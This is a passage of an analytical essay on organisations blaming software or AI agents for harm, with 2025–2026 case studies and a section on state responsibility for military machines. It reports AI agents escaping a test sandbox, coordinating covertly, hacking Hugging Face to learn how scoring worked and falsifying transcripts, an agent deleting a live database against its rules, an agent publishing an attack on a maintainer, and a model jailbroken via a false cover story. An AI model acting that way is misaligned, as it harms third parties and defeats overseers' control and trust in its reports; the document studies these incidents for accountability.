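Employees can blame software for their own reasons, without their employer planning it. In *AI as A Scapegoat*, Chen, Yang and Fu (2025) studied this with data from a Chinese company whose chatbot and human staff served customers as equal partners on Taobao, an online marketplace. Staff sometimes shifted blame onto the chatbot, and the study examines how this affects customers' ratings of the service and their decisions to buy.

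A simple comparison would be misleading, because staff have most reason to blame the chatbot in conversations that are already going badly. Chen and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes how often staff shift blame but has no other effect on the customer. The method can separate the effect of the excuse from the effect of the bad conversation. It can't show whether the excuse was true, and a worker who blames the chatbot may well be right.

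Unlike the experiments on blame, the study concerns real customers and real jobs. It also suggests another way a sincere but false claim of autonomy could arise. Northgate's chief executive might blame the agent because the staff who work with it had already blamed it.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

A firm that attributes layoffs to AI claims that the technology made the jobs unnecessary, not that a machine dismissed anyone. This makes the managers' decision look less like a choice. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced US job cuts, found that employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts they announced in 2025.

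Some of those employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that firms were presenting layoffs as good news, because investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or earlier over-hiring. It reasoned that output per worker should have been growing faster if AI was replacing people on a large scale. That evidence covers the whole economy, so it can't show which firms were being misleading.

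When Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was a transformative technology and that the company needed to be leaner. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were driven by culture, and not really by money or, for the moment, by AI. Amazon had not said outright in its message to staff that AI was doing the work of departing employees, so many readers may have inferred this.

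In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox to its mass layoff notice form for firms to say whether automation is a cause. By early 2026, roughly 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked it. A firm could honestly tell investors that AI is behind its layoffs and still leave the box empty if it cut jobs to pay for AI, or because it expected AI to do the work later, though the mismatch looks evasive. AI has become much better at office work since early 2026, so firms that attribute layoffs to it may now be right more often.

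These firms don't fit any of Northgate's histories, because their managers intended the layoffs and said so. A false claim about AI would hide the reason for the layoffs. That would still be agency laundering, because employees who lose their jobs are owed the real reason.

### Blaming the person instead

Sometimes a human takes the blame for a machine instead, acting as a "moral crumple zone". On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking down.

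Uber suspended its tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board had by then published a fuller account. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her. The software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing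 factors.

Uber's launch was careless, and most of the blame fell on Vasquez, the driver, who had the least say in it. But Vasquez was partly at fault, since an attentive driver could probably have braked in time. Prosecutors, more than Uber, singled Vasquez out.

Uber had blamed a driver more directly 15 months earlier, when one of its test cars ran a red light in San Francisco. It called the incident human error and suspended the driver. In 2017 the New York Times, citing internal documents and two employees, reported that the car had been driving itself and that Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area. Uber's statement left out the software's role, though the company could reply that the driver should have stopped the car.

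Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* collects similar cases. In 2023 a Microsoft travel article recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and suggested going on an empty stomach. Microsoft blamed human error and said the text came from algorithmic techniques with human review, not from a language model. TuSimple also blamed human error after one of its self-driving trucks swerved into a concrete barrier in 2022, though analysts disputed that explanation. Truthout acknowledges that outsiders can't know exactly what happened in the Microsoft case, but it expects AI companies to keep using such explanations to protect their products.

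Companies can also shift blame onto users in advance. Maitra and colleagues point to OpenAI's small notice telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Air Canada tried something similar after the fact, when it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

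### How many of the excuses were proven pretexts

Nobody has proved that an organisation in any of the main cases intended the harm and blamed the software to hide it. Only two of the organisations, Air Canada and Stanford, blamed the software.

| Case | The organisation's explanation | Closest history on present evidence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Not liable for what its chatbot told a customer | Careless launch | Nobody alleged it |
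| Stanford | The algorithm didn't work | Careless launch, perhaps with a known error left in place | Not proved |
| UnitedHealth | Doctors made every denial | Disputed | Alleged, undecided |
| RealPage | Critics misunderstand the product | Disputed; an open target if the allegations are true | Alleged; some suits settled, others continue |
| Uber, 2018 | Little public comment on fault; prosecutors charged the driver | Careless launch | Nobody alleged it |

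This count is weaker evidence of the organisations' innocence than it seems, because hardly anyone has had to rule on intent. Rivers needed only to find negligence. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth are about whether it kept the promises in its policies, so the plaintiffs could win without showing that it wanted to deny necessary care. The RealPage settlements ended those disputes before a court made any finding.

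Volkswagen passed off a deliberate design as a malfunction, although no AI was involved. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. After researchers measured far higher emissions on the road in 2014, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its new models, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice. The excuse failed because outsiders could measure the emissions without the company's records, and because regulators could withhold approval the company needed.

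Lawsuits and leaks are also a poor guide to how common pretexts are. If a pretext works, people remember the harm as an accident and have little reason to investigate. Lawyers prefer cases with defendants who can pay and victims who are easy to identify. Reporters prefer cases with a striking excuse, which is how a dispute over C$880 became the best-known example.

Finding no proven pretexts in five cases barely helps to show whether organisations lie when they blame an algorithm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of all such excuses are false and that investigators expose one false excuse in twenty. Then only 1% of excuses would be proven pretexts, and five cases chosen at random would include none about 95% of the time. If no organisation ever lied, they would include none 100% of the time.

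## Cases: AI agents said to have acted on their own in 2026

Air Canada's chatbot and Stanford's formula could do little except give an answer. In 2026 several AI developers reported that agents that chose their own steps, like Northgate's, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The developers both built and ran these agents, so no separate customer or supplier could contradict their account.

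### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into some of its servers over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the attack within hours from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It couldn't tell which AI model the attacker had used, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without restrictions. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

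Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The models got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet before the break-in. OpenAI's first explanation was that they were "hyperfocused" on the test and broke in to get the solutions, which they expected to find there.

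OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published fuller accounts on 26 August. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents divided up the work, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

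The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Many agents had found a shortcut to the hidden answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

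### What OpenAI had decided beforehand

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and in August it described the agents' behaviour as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But OpenAI had itself created many of the conditions for the attack:

- It told the models to hack. The test's prompts asked for advanced attacks by complex routes, though against the test's own software and not against Hugging Face.
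- It made the models less likely to refuse, and it left off the filters that stop customers from using them for high-risk hacking.
- It didn't monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, although it had software for this and used it on much of its other work.
- It relied on the isolated environment to keep the models in.
- It resumed testing after warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and testing restarted, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

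OpenAI had a good reason to loosen the refusals, because a developer learns little about how much damage a model could do if the model refuses to try. But this meant relying more on other safeguards, some of which were missing, and OpenAI has since measured the effect of the missing ones. In later runs of the same test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors.

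This case most closely matches the careless launch, one of Northgate's four histories. The agents' methods were misaligned, since OpenAI wanted neither the cheating nor the break-in. That doesn't excuse how OpenAI ran the test, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### How much of this outsiders could check

Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. The incident did publicize how powerful the models were, and OpenAI's July announcement invited security teams to apply for access to them. That may have given OpenAI a reason to describe the attack dramatically once it had happened. But the company probably didn't plan the attack for publicity, because afterwards it put its largest planned training run on hold and locked away the research model that had led the attack.

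The best independent evidence on whether anyone ordered the attack on Hugging Face comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted agent transcripts. An order should have left some trace in these. Instead, the investigators could follow the attack from one agent's discovery through the messages that drew in hundreds of others. They found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent wrote, in a passage that OpenAI published, that it was "arguably unauthorized", and some others refused to take part. If somebody had told the agents to attack, they would have had little reason to debate whether they had permission.

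OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs came earlier, so the investigation offers little on what OpenAI's staff knew or why they resumed testing, though it is good evidence that the agents didn't need an order. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, criticizes the company's own technical report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Ruling out intent or measuring carelessness would require that reasoning.

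The transcripts have flaws too. The agents expected the scoring program to read them, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. Even so, future deployers can use the finding as a new excuse. People would normally suspect that someone at the company altered a log to hide something, but a deployer can now blame the agent and cite a real case.

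The explanation of the agents' motives also changed between July and August, from stealing solutions to finding out how the scoring worked. The change doesn't seem to be a sign of an improvised excuse, because outside investigators reached the new explanation by reading transcripts, and it didn't make OpenAI look any better.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Anthropic's models hacked three other organisations during tests. Anthropic then reviewed whether its models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing had led a model to go online by itself and hack another company. Google disclosed a similar incident, but Tucker does not give its cause.

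"Misconfiguration" and "misaligned" suggest different remedies. If somebody at Meta chose a wrong setting, Meta only has to correct it, whereas if OpenAI's models were misaligned, OpenAI has to change how it trains them. But an incident like these probably requires both an environment that the model can get out of and a model that will do so. Correcting the setting doesn't fix a model that starts hacking other companies whenever it can get online, and better training doesn't excuse an insecure environment. Each company's word directs attention to one half of the problem, and neither word identifies the person who made the decision.

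These incidents can't all be stories that companies tell to promote their products. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one at the UK AI Security Institute, where agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people during a security test. The institute is a government body that sells no models, and it gains little from appearing to lose control of one.

Moody also describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. If so, nobody outside the company could investigate while the evidence was fresh, and the wiki's owner may not have known whom to ask.

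### Whether anyone told the agents to do it

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), disputed the companies' accounts at a Reuters event on 25 September. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had reportedly hacked an Australian government website, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that in many cases companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but that from the audit trails "we'll know, they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

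That wording comes from *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026). "We'll know" may be a mishearing of "well, no". If so, Ferguson was reporting what audit trails had already shown. Otherwise, he may have been predicting what they would show. He doesn't name any particular audit trail in the quoted remarks. A post on X that spread the clip was less careful, stating that audit trails show the agents "were told to do it".

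Ferguson compared the incidents to an internet joke in which a man tells a computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. The comparison partly fits the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did tell its models to hack. But the man in the joke chose the website, whereas nobody has published an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and the agents' doubts about whether they had permission are evidence against one. If the FTC has seen such an instruction, the breach was misuse and OpenAI's account is false. The FTC may be better able to find out now that it has confirmed an inquiry, as reported in Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

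Ferguson may have meant something weaker, that people who use a dangerous tool should answer for what it does. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, takes him to be objecting that companies talk about agents as if they were people in order to escape liability. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for a similar reason, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) warns journalists against it. They have a point, because the word invites readers to blame the machine. But the choice of word can't settle whether OpenAI's staff intended the breach.

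DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, accepts that no human directed each step, but thinks that "human choices defined the episode" because OpenAI asked for advanced hacking, reduced the system's refusals and relied on containment that failed. On the evidence he had, the system pursued its assigned objective throughout, even after the containment failed.

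DeBardeleben wrote before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their August accounts, which complicate his claim. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to learn something that might help the rest. The agents were still pursuing the objective in the sense that the group was trying to get everyone a passing score, but they had given up on the task itself. OpenAI had asked each agent to solve a hacking exercise, and by then many were working on how to fake a solution.

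DeBardeleben's main conclusion is that people should answer for the conditions in which an agent acts. It doesn't depend on whether the agents stuck to their objective, because OpenAI chose those conditions either way. But his claim about the objective could mislead an investigator. When an agent does what its deployer asked, in a way the deployer would have welcomed, that is some evidence that the deployer set an open target like the Northgate director's, whereas an agent faking its results and embarrassing its deployer is some evidence against this.

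Former US Justice Department officials mostly see carelessness as a more promising question than intent. Kiran Raj told Tucker that nothing indicates the companies directed their agents to enter another network, and that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the hacks intentional. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. These views are compatible, since Raj was discussing what the companies wanted and Zweiback how much risk they took with other people's computers.

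Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. That is an understandable way to ration investigators, but someone who misuses AI can make deliberate harm look unintended. If the FBI waits for signs of intent before it asks for a company's records, it will leave alone anyone who hides their intent successfully.

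### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the incident. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the company's systems when it had a problem with its login details. It came across an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be deleted with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform didn't ask anyone to confirm it.

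PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Brinsa argues that the agent still stayed within the access it had, so the company's own arrangements made the deletion possible. This is mostly right, but "access it had" can mean either access the agent was deliberately given or access it was able to find. Nobody seems to have given the agent that token for that job, but somebody had left it where the agent could find it.

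The deletion harmed PocketOS itself, so no one there had an apparent reason to want it. The case also involved several companies with different interests. PocketOS might blame the agent, the agent's suppliers might blame the token, and the cloud provider's records could help settle which was at fault. OpenAI's test involved no outside suppliers who could dispute the company's account of what it had told its models.

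A deployer who wanted the harm could copy the arrangement. As with the clinical trial agent that Li and colleagues tested, a written rule against the harm could make the deployer appear to have acted in good faith, and a token left in the wrong file would look like an oversight.

After the deletion, the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had broken. The confession made headlines, but it is poor evidence because a language model can produce a fluent apology for whatever a user says it has done. The PocketOS confession also didn't explain why a token that could delete live data was in that file. Such a confession is useful to any deployer that wants to draw attention to the agent's character and away from its permissions.

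### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a piece of code because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It had searched his earlier contributions for material to use against him.

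The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had supervised it very lightly, hadn't told it to attack Shambaugh and hadn't read the post before it appeared. They also released the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator wasn't sure where some of the lines had come from.

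The rejected code, the blog post and the account's activity times were all public. The account kept working day and night for more than two days, which suggests that software was running it rather than a person pretending to be software. Outsiders couldn't see the operator's private messages to the agent or check whether the released file was the one in use at the time. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written the attack without an order, but he couldn't rule one out.

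If the operator told the truth, they carelessly gave an agent a combative personality and let it publish without review. But an operator who had instructed the agent to humiliate Shambaugh could have released the same statement and the same file, so the public evidence would be nearly identical either way. The operator was also anonymous and had little to lose if people didn't believe them, whereas a company that blames its agent still has to face customers and regulators.

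The kind of harm also makes it easier for a deployer to blame the agent's autonomy. Shambaugh lost no money or data, so few investigators would spend months demanding records from a hosting company. Someone could therefore harass a critic through an agent with a hostile personality and expect little scrutiny, whereas a break-in at Hugging Face was certain to bring in security specialists.

### Why the next claim will be easier to believe

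Nobody has proved that any of these deployers used an agent's autonomy to cover for a harm they intended, and most of the evidence suggests carelessness. But the public learned of the laboratory incidents largely because the companies announced them. A company that had ordered a break-in would be less likely to announce it, so honest deployers are probably overrepresented in these cases. OpenAI is a partial exception, because Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

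These incidents would still be very useful to a dishonest deployer. Suppose Northgate's director had an agent break into the rival's booking system, and Northgate then said it had been running a security test. It could explain the missing refusals as part of the test. It could say the agent had picked the rival's servers because it expected to find something useful there, and that the agent had caused any gaps in the log. If Northgate took a week to notice, it could point out that OpenAI had also taken a week. Each part of this story now has a precedent, though most people would have found it far-fetched before July 2026.

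But the precedents make carelessness harder to excuse. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the whole world and predicted that other companies' models would soon be as capable, so a deployer that now runs hacking tests without monitoring has been warned publicly.

Hugging Face's experience also shows how little a victim can learn from its own records, even good ones. It had more than 17,000 logged actions and a reconstructed timeline, yet it took the incident for an attack by somebody who had chosen a model with no effective restrictions, and the evidence fitted that explanation. The breach looked like misuse for five days, until OpenAI explained what it had asked its models to do and the breach came to be seen as misalignment. OpenAI was very probably telling the truth, but Hugging Face's log couldn't have exposed a lie about the instructions, because it recorded only what the agents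 did on Hugging Face's side.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to one, and it was far more than most victims get. They did it on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose the period.

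## Military cases and international law: can a state disown what its machines did?

Armed forces usually investigate their own machines and can classify what they find. OpenAI at least let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, but the victim of a stray drone or missile may get only a statement from a foreign ministry.

In the main cases below, governments blamed the wind or denied involvement, and one government's ally blamed jamming. No government said that an AI system had decided to do harm. But a state that someday blames an AI weapon will probably make similar arguments, and the same law will apply.

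### A balloon, drones and an air defence battery

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska, and it later crossed the United States. The Pentagon made this public on 2 February. The next day China's foreign ministry said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that could steer only a little. The ministry said westerly winds had blown it far off course and that it had entered American airspace because of "force majeure", a legal term for an overwhelming or unforeseen event that excuses a state from an obligation. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February.

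American officials said that the balloon carried equipment for intercepting communications, which a weather balloon doesn't need. At first they also said it could manoeuvre. But in September 2023 Mark Milley, then the top US general, said that intelligence agencies were highly confident it had collected nothing over the United States, and that its motor couldn't overcome the winds at that height. China may therefore have lied about the balloon's purpose but told the truth about its route. No public evidence shows whether anyone in China chose that route.

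It is less clear whether Russia meant its drones to enter Poland. On the night of 9 September 2025 Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones, and about 20 flew into Poland, where Polish and allied aircraft shot down several. Russia's defence ministry said that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and that its drones had a range of no more than 700 km. The chief of staff of Belarus, Russia's ally, said that the drones had lost their way because both sides were jamming navigation signals, and that Belarus had warned Poland while they were in the air. A Polish general confirmed that Belarus had done so. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted that the incursion was not a mistake, while President Trump said that it could have been.

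Jamming does send drones astray. Many of those that reached Poland were unarmed decoys, which would suit a test of NATO's air defences, but Russia sends decoys with most of its large attacks on Ukraine. So many drones probably entered Poland for a shared reason. If each of 400 drones had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, 20 or more would almost never do so on one night. The reason could have been an order or a jammer, since a jammer affects many drones at once. Poland and several allies believe that Russia sent the drones into Poland deliberately, but they haven't published proof of an order.

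Automation can also fail without anyone suspecting a motive. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later observed that the Patriot was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it.

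The United States had no reason to kill its own pilot or an ally's. A malfunction is easy to believe when it hurts the deployer's own side, as with PocketOS's deleted database. A state that deliberately shot down a rival's aircraft could give the same account of broad criteria and a trusting crew, and it would be much harder to check.

### Why an army might prefer to say that humans decided

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that helped the Israeli army choose targets in Gaza. Six anonymous intelligence officers said that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was male, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

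The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the software existed and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much those people checked. The approval records that could settle this are not public.

Like UnitedHealth, the army said that humans had made every decision, and it had a legal reason to say so. International humanitarian law, the law on how to fight a war, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An army that said its software had chosen a target on its own would come close to admitting that nobody had verified the target. The autonomy defence is therefore riskier for an army that selects targets deliberately than for Northgate, which has no duty to check each of its agent's actions. The defence is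 better suited to a state whose drone strayed, because the state can say that it made no attack and so had no target to verify.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children, though other counts exceed 170. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said the military had relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify its top-priority targets. Critics soon suspected that AI had chosen the school.

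First-hand reporting mostly supported a different explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Post that the initial inquiry appeared to show that the United States had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. Just Security describes physical evidence that the strike was American. Experts thought fragments from the site looked like parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

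*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said the site would have been on a target list people had compiled over decades. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed that the site was a school, but analysts missed the information or didn't add it to the database. Albergotti suggests that AI might have caught the error.

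CNN's reporting, carried by KEYT, suggests the strike was worse than the oversight that account implies. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Nobody has published evidence that anyone wanted to hit a school. Of Northgate's four histories, this case most resembles the careless launch, though commanders who override a specific warning are more at fault than people who never thought about the risk. The role of AI remains unclear. O'Connor reports that media accounts have cited an over-reliance on AI alongside the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, O'Connor adds. These accounts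 and Albergotti's can both be true if people put the school on the list and software then helped push the list through faster than anyone could check it. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says operators have very little time to review targets.

The Pentagon may not have the records to show whether AI was involved in a particular strike. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets, but US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If a military doesn't record when it uses AI, neither it nor its critics can prove whether the AI was at fault.

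In this case critics blamed the AI, a claim that would have helped the Pentagon. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, warns that people will be tempted to blame the technology if investigators confirm that AI played a part. She blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets and its decision to close the offices it set up to reduce civilian deaths.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

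In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, harvested passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

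Claude's autonomy did little to hide the operators' intentions. They chose the targets, told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Someone who needs a false story to get an AI to cooperate can't easily claim later that the AI acted on its own. Anthropic could see the story only because the group used Anthropic's service instead of running an open model on its own machines.

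Attributing the campaign to China required linking its operators to the government. Anthropic said it had high confidence in this attribution but didn't publish its evidence. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked technical details, such as internet addresses, that would have let them compare the attack with earlier ones. Anthropic had the best view of the accounts and prompts, but outsiders have to rely on its judgment about who was behind them. China denied involvement and said it opposes hacking.

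China didn't need to blame Claude, because a government that denies knowing the hackers doesn't have to explain what their software did. The same denial works equally well for attacks that people carry out by hand.

### Whether the act belongs to the state

The main rules on when a state is responsible come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law, which binds states even without one. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. It may still avoid responsibility if a recognised excuse applies, such as force majeure.

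A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by proving that a colonel acted against orders, and it would be odd if it could do so by proving that a drone did something it wasn't instructed to do. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considers it a weak argument that a state isn't responsible for its own malfunctioning weapon. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, goes further and calls attribution to the state "unquestionable", even for strikes that the user didn't intend. Otherwise, she argues, it might become impossible to establish that states had broken the law in combat.

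Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that a few scholars have denied that a fully autonomous machine's conduct is attributable to a state that lacks direct and effective control over it. She rejects this for existing weapons, because a commander always authorises their use. For hypothetical weapons that could rewrite their own rules, she proposes treating the machine as an agent of the state, much like one of its organs. A state could not then escape responsibility by insisting that its weapon acted independently.

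A state can disown harm done by human proxies much more easily than harm done by its machines. It is legally responsible for what a private group does only if it instructs, directs or controls that conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. If a navy launches an armed drone, the question of control over a private group doesn't arise, because the navy is a state organ. A state that wants to disown an AI attack would therefore do best to have private hackers or a militia run the agent, because it could then dispute its link to them.

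### Force majeure

Even if an act is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation, the state can plead force majeure. Albader examines how this plea would apply to an autonomous weapon that malfunctions and attacks civilians. The table lists her conclusions alongside the arguments China could make about the balloon.

| Condition | Malfunctioning weapon, according to Albader | The Chinese balloon |
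|---|---|---|
| An irresistible force or an unforeseen event | Not met, because earlier malfunctions have warned states | The wind may have been irresistible, though forecasters can predict it |
| Beyond the state's control | Not met, because the state chose to deploy the weapon | Perhaps met once the balloon was in the air |
| Made it materially impossible to comply | Possibly met, depending on the facts | Perhaps met, if the motor couldn't overcome the wind |
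| Not due to the state's own conduct | Possibly met, for instance after a hack | Doubtful, because China launched a balloon that could barely steer |
| The state hadn't assumed the risk | Never met | Disputable |

Tribunals have applied force majeure narrowly. In 1906 officers on a French warship accidentally killed an American during firing practice, and France had to pay because its officers had been negligent. By contrast, an arbitral tribunal accepted force majeure when France claimed the return of lighthouses that Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and enemy action had then destroyed. A state can still rely on the plea in wartime, but usually not if it was careless.

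Albader puts most weight on the last condition. A state that deploys an autonomous weapon knows that the weapon may malfunction or be hacked, so in her view the state accepts that risk. She compares this to the treaty on damage from space objects, which makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault.

This argument may be too broad, because every weapon can malfunction, and if deploying one always meant accepting that risk, states could never plead force majeure for any weapon. Yet Albader also reports that the International Law Commission accepted that force majeure might cover bombs released by accident from an aircraft in unavoidable distress. The commission's commentary adds that a state must have assumed the risk unequivocally to lose the plea on that ground. The space treaty also weakens the argument, because states expressly agreed to liability under it and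 have signed nothing similar for autonomous weapons. Albader's conclusion is still probably right in most cases, but for the more ordinary reason that malfunctions of AI weapons are now foreseeable.

China's wording fits this standard, because the commission's commentary gives bad weather that pushes a state's aircraft into another country as an example of force majeure. Belarus's account of the drones in Poland would be a weaker plea for Russia. Both sides had been jamming each other for years, so anyone who launched hundreds of drones towards western Ukraine could expect some to stray.

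### An honest mistake about an attack

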